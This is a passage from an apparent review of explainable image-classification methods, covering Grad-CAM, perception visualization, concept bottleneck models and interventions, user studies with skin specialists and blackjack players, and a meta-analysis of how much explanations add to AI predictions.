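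The participants were graduate students from courses related to machine learning, assigned alternately to two surveys, one with Grad-CAM maps and one with perception visualization. Both surveys used the same 30 photographs, of which the network had classified 16 correctly and 14 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants saw the explanation and chose the model's prediction from four classes, or said that they could not tell. Most of the wrong options were other objects in the photograph, so the answer was rarely obvious. Guessing among the four classes would give 25% accuracy.

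| What participants saw | Model was wrong | Model was right | All 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (58 people) | 8.3% | 95.9% | 55.0% |
| Perception visualization (40 people) | 35.0% | 75.5% | 56.6% |

Both differences between the groups were highly significant, but they were in opposite directions and almost cancelled out over the whole survey. People who saw Grad-CAM maps mostly named an object that was in the photograph. This worked when the network was right but not when it was wrong, so they did worse than guessing on its errors. The reconstructions made people less likely to give the obvious answer.

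Some of the improvement on errors could come from people simply doubting the network, since those who ignored the photograph and guessed would have scored 25%. The group with reconstructions scored 35%, with a standard error of 3 points, so the reconstructions did convey something about what the network had recognised, although people still predicted most of its errors incorrectly.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model fails. At the accuracies in the table, people would predict more decisions correctly with perception visualization than with Grad-CAM only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they would predict about 87% of its decisions with Grad-CAM and 71% with perception visualization. Giulivi and colleagues intended their method for developers who examine a model's errors, for whom it matters less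 how well people predict the model's correct decisions. But these developers already know what the model predicted. They need to find out why it failed and what training pictures would fix it, and the survey did not test whether the method helps with either.

People could also see the explanation while they answered, so a reconstruction could reveal the answer, and the survey did not measure whether they had learned a rule that applied to new pictures.

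The groups may not have been equivalent either. The researchers assigned equal numbers to each survey, but more people abandoned the one with reconstructions, perhaps because the pictures were unclear. Those who finished it may have been more patient or more interested than the average participant. Every group saw an explanation, and none saw the whole reconstruction without the Grad-CAM mask, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the reconstructed content from that of its location. Giulivi and colleagues recommend showing perception visualization together with Grad-CAM for purposes other than examining errors, but no one in the survey saw both.

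## Do combined explanations help people classify images and make decisions?

An explanation improves a doctor's diagnosis only if it helps her see when to accept or overrule the classifier's answer, or shows her something in the image that she had missed. Being able to predict the classifier's answer doesn't directly help her, because the software displays it anyway.

When there are only two possible diagnoses, the accuracy of the person and the model together is

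T = a·r + (1 − a)·s

Here a is the share of cases the model gets right, r is the share of its correct answers that the person accepts, and s is the share of its wrong answers that the person overrules. Someone who accepts every answer is as accurate as the model. If the model is right 80% of the time, rejecting 1% of its correct answers lowers accuracy as much as overruling 4% of its wrong answers raises it. An explanation that exposes some errors but makes people more sceptical in general can therefore make them less accurate.

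Combined explanations look well suited to this problem. Müller cites Fok and Weld's (2023) suggestion that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The word "scale" next to a marked patch of skin lets a dermatologist check whether the skin there is scaly. Even if it is, the diagnosis may be wrong because the model gave that concept too much weight.

### Concept bottleneck models and interventions

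Concept bottleneck models, the kind that Enouen and Galhotra's users corrected, make this checking part of the model. Koh and colleagues introduced them in 2020. One part of the network, g, gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 for an image x, and a second part, f, turns the scores into a label:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Unlike CRP and CRAFT, a bottleneck model has to learn its named concepts during training, usually from images that people have labelled. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) describes a typical case in which a network scored six signs of disease in photographs of the retina and a simple statistical model used the scores to grade the disease.

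Because the label depends only on the scores, a user can change a score and see what the model would then predict, which is called an intervention. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease when 2 × bleeding + 1 × deposits is greater than 1.5, and it scores an image 0.2 for bleeding and 0.6 for deposits. The total is 1.0, so the model reports no disease. If a doctor sees bleeding in the image and raises that score to 1, the total becomes 2.6 and the diagnosis changes. If she instead raises only the deposits score to 1, the total becomes 1.4 and the diagnosis stays the same. Her correction helps only if the model gives enough weight to the concept she corrects.

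Researchers often test interventions without users. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a program replaced every wrong concept value in a cancer-imaging model with the true one. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. These gains assume a user who finds every wrong value and corrects it properly.

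A concept bottleneck model does not show where in an image it found a concept, so researchers add a saliency map, but the map may highlight an area that doesn't match the concept. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that the maps for a number of concepts fell outside the area where the concept was. In one version of a chest X-ray model, the maps for all the concepts looked very similar, so the separate findings a doctor would see were apparently all based on the same evidence.

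### Skin specialists with and without maps

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested bottleneck models with people who had to make the decision themselves, in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Their first study had 12 participants, all doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed the same ten images, which showed either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble it. The model scored 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It classified 88.5% of its test images correctly, but only seven of the ten in the study.

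All participants saw the model's prediction and its concept scores, and could edit each score with a slider. Half of them also saw saliency maps.

| | Concepts and editing | Concepts, editing and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on melanoma | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy on seborrhoeic keratosis | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Agreement with the model's first prediction | 76.7% | 78.3% |

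The gain of 6.7 percentage points means 49 correct answers out of 60 instead of 45, and three of the four extra correct answers were for melanomas. Furby and colleagues report a p-value of 0.09 from a one-tailed test for improvement. A two-tailed test, which allows for harm too, would give about 0.18. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 17.

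The study therefore can't show whether maps help specialists who already have concepts. It also had no group that worked without any help, saw only the model's answer, or saw only the maps. Both groups beat the model's 70%, but these doctors might have done just as well without the model.

The groups differed more visibly in their behaviour, with participants making 82 edits without maps and 11 with them. Furby and colleagues think the maps gave enough insight into the model to make editing less necessary. However, two people made almost 60 of the 93 edits, so the difference may be due to which group they happened to be in.

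Ratings did not follow accuracy closely. On a five-point scale, participants who saw maps agreed more strongly that they had understood the explanations (4.20 against 3.33), but less strongly that the explanations helped them understand causality (2.80 against 3.17). Overall scores for explanation quality were almost identical, at 0.67 with maps and 0.68 without.

### Blackjack with a good and a bad adviser

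The second study, by Furby and colleagues, was larger and included some of the groups missing from the first. The researchers recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of blackjack each. A model suggested a move based on a picture of the cards. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the best move in a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score.

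Half the participants had a model that chose the right move 98.9% of the time in testing. The other half had one that was right 81.3% of the time, because it was trained on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move. The other groups also saw concepts, concepts with sliders, or concepts with sliders and saliency maps. The table separates people who used the sliders from those who had them but didn't use them.

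| What participants had | Accuracy, good model | Agreement, good model | Accuracy, bad model | Agreement, bad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% | 73.9% |
| Concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 78.8% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 92.9% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Concepts, sliders and maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
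| Concepts, sliders and maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 100.0% | 86.6% | 89.5% |

Participants did better with concepts alone than with the bare suggestion, for both models. The combined difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), though it was one of many comparisons. Participants were 74.4% accurate in the game they played without the model. That game always came first, so practice may account for some of the later improvement.

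Adding maps to concepts and sliders did not consistently improve accuracy. People who had maps were somewhat more accurate with the bad model but no more accurate with the good one. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison, and the standard errors range from about 2 to 6 points. The most accurate group had concepts without sliders or maps. This study also had no group that saw maps without concepts.

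Blackjack is also an odd task for testing whether showing location helps. Anyone can find and read the cards, so players learn little about the picture from a saliency map. The map could only help them notice that the model had misread a card, and they could notice that just as well from a wrong total.

#### Why editing did not help more

People who edited concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who did not. The paper's text mentions a trend in favour of editing, but its results table shows 83.3% accuracy for those who edited and 84.7% for those who did not. The comparison is also weak because participants chose whether to edit.

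The edits usually made the concept scores more accurate but seldom improved the model's prediction, except for the bad blackjack model. In the skin study, only 14 of the 93 edits changed the predicted label. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. Users also made many edits as experiments rather than corrections, moving a slider to see what would happen and then moving it back. Simulated interventions leave out both this experimentation and the difference in the concepts people and models use.

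Editing may be more useful when the user is the authority on the concept. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommended documents based on a list of the user's interests. Users who edited the list raised the accuracy of the recommendations by 20% to 47%. People know their own interests best, whereas a dermatologist's judgment about a "plaque" can be as uncertain as the model's prediction. In another experiment they cite, letting participants choose which parts of an image the model should consider did not improve their accuracy, which was 72.7%, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions.

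### Signs of over-reliance

Furby and colleagues measure trust by how often skin specialists agreed with the model, and they see signs of overtrust. On images where the specialists made no edits, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was correct on only 70% of the images. On images where they did make edits, they agreed with its first prediction 65.6% of the time. The researchers infer that editing helped the specialists adjust their trust to the model's accuracy.

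A simpler explanation is that agreement was higher on the unedited images because the model was right more often on them. Doctors are more likely to edit when they doubt a prediction, so the model probably did better than 70% on the images they left unedited.

Combining accuracy and agreement over all the images gives a better indication. If every answer was one of two diagnoses, the published figures imply that the doctors accepted roughly 90% of the model's correct predictions and about half of its wrong ones. They overruled about 56% of the errors with maps and about 47% without, a difference of one or two answers. So the combined explanation did not stop specialists from repeating many of the model's mistakes. The figures don't show whether it caused any of the specialists' mistakes, because the same images may have been difficult for both the doctors and the model.

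In the blackjack study, the evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the paper suggests. People who edited concepts agreed with the good model 93% to 100% of the time but were no more accurate than people without explanations, which Furby and colleagues interpret as possible over-trust. However, the agreement figures cover only the moves on which people edited something (20 moves for the good model, six of them in the group with maps), while the accuracy figures cover all the moves those people made. An answer also counted as agreement if it matched any prediction the model gave before, during or after the edits, so when an edit changed the prediction, more than one answer counted. If there were only two possible labels, as in the skin study, every answer would count in that case.

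Over-reliance is better documented for saliency maps alone than for combined explanations. Müller found several studies in which maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one of these, by Cau and colleagues (2023), people became more likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure and less likely when it was confident. Maps can also draw attention away from what they leave out, and chess players tended to miss important features that a map did not highlight. A combined explanation could reduce these problems if people check the concept, or make them worse if the concept's name makes the highlighted area more convincing. To find out which happens, an experiment would have to compare maps with and without concepts and score the cases the model gets wrong separately.

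### Sorting birds the way a model does

Müller's review includes only one image-focused test of a combined explanation, from *Embedding deep networks into visual explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2021). Participants were asked to sort pictures of very similar birds into groups. They could not reproduce the AI's grouping with a standard saliency map, but they did better with a set of maps that each showed a different feature.

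For example, if a single map highlights the heads of two birds, separate maps could show that the model used the beak in one and a patch of colour in the other. The maps had no names, so the benefit may have come from more precise locations as much as from concepts.

The study provides less evidence about decisions, because participants had to match the AI's grouping. Someone who followed a mistaken AI perfectly would score well, but a birdwatcher using the AI needs to notice the mistake.

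### Medical models with concepts and locations

Developers of medical classifiers have begun to build concept locations into bottleneck models instead of adding maps afterwards. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) trains a model with rough information about where each concept should appear. The model scored 0.815 on a measure of how much of its activation fell inside the lesion, compared with 0.149 for an ordinary bottleneck model. Diagnosis also improved slightly, with an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary bottleneck model and 0.874 for a standard network.

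These results describe the model working alone, without radiologists. They make it more plausible that a radiologist could check for a concept where the map places it, and the maps no longer have the obvious fault of pointing to the wrong tissue. But a map trained to stay within the lesion will probably look reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong. An experiment with radiologists would be needed to show whether this leads them to accept more errors.

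*Show and Tell* (2025) lets users edit a concept in one part of an image. In one example, a model had mistaken traffic lights for street signs, and editing the concept maps in that area corrected its prediction. In the accompanying user study, for each concept, 25 people looked at the five images that activated it most and rated whether the images had a common theme and whether the concept's name fitted. The concepts scored higher than the units of a conventional network, so people should find them easier to recognise. The study did not test editing or ask participants to make decisions using the concepts.

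In one image classification experiment that did give people concepts, Chiaburu and colleagues (2024) asked participants to identify species of wild bees, first without help and then with the AI's prediction. Some groups also saw concept-based explanations or example images with the prediction. Haag reports that accuracy improved, especially on difficult images, but that people who saw example images tended to trust the AI blindly. Most combined explanations may carry the same risk because reference images are a central part of them.

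### What explanations add to the AI's answer

A person who receives a prediction and an explanation may do better because of the prediction alone. Haag's meta-analysis of 33 studies separates the two effects and measures them in standard deviations, meaning relative to how much people's scores normally vary.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
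| AI with explanation against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With an effect size of 0.09, the average person who sees an explanation does better than about 54% of people who see only the AI's answer, so most of the benefit of explained AI comes from the answer.

Even this small estimate may be too high. As in the earlier version of his analysis, Haag found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, which arises, for example, when researchers do not describe how they assigned people to groups. The gain from explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

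The estimated effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered (including saliency maps), 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences were not significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The intervals for example-based explanations and counterfactuals both include a moderate benefit of 0.2, so the types may differ by more than the analysis could detect.

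None of this evidence directly tests combined explanations. Haag's categories did not include concept-based explanations, and the analysis used only the example-image group from the bee experiment. Many of the other studies asked people to judge things like loan applications or online comments. Finding that three types of explanation perform alike does not show how two of them would perform together, particularly if each supplies what the other lacks.

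The meta-analysis gives reason to doubt large effects from small experiments. In the skin study, adding maps produced a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations, nine times Haag's average of 0.09 for adding any explanation. If the true benefit were 0.09, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Trials with a dozen specialists can detect only very large benefits, and when one finds a benefit, its estimate will usually be too high.

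More information can also make an explanation less useful. Haag cites an experiment by Herm (2023) on classifying medical images, in which explanations of why the AI had reached a particular answer took less mental effort and led to better performance than more extensive ones. A display with five concepts, their maps and several reference images for each is extensive, and a busy doctor may not study it.

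Haag's analysis also excluded studies of one promising use, in which people saw explanations only after completing a task, as feedback for the next one. Saliency maps have helped most consistently with images when used this way, by teaching beginners where to look. Adding a named concept could also teach them what to look for, and a learner who has understood the concept no longer needs to decide whether to trust the AI.
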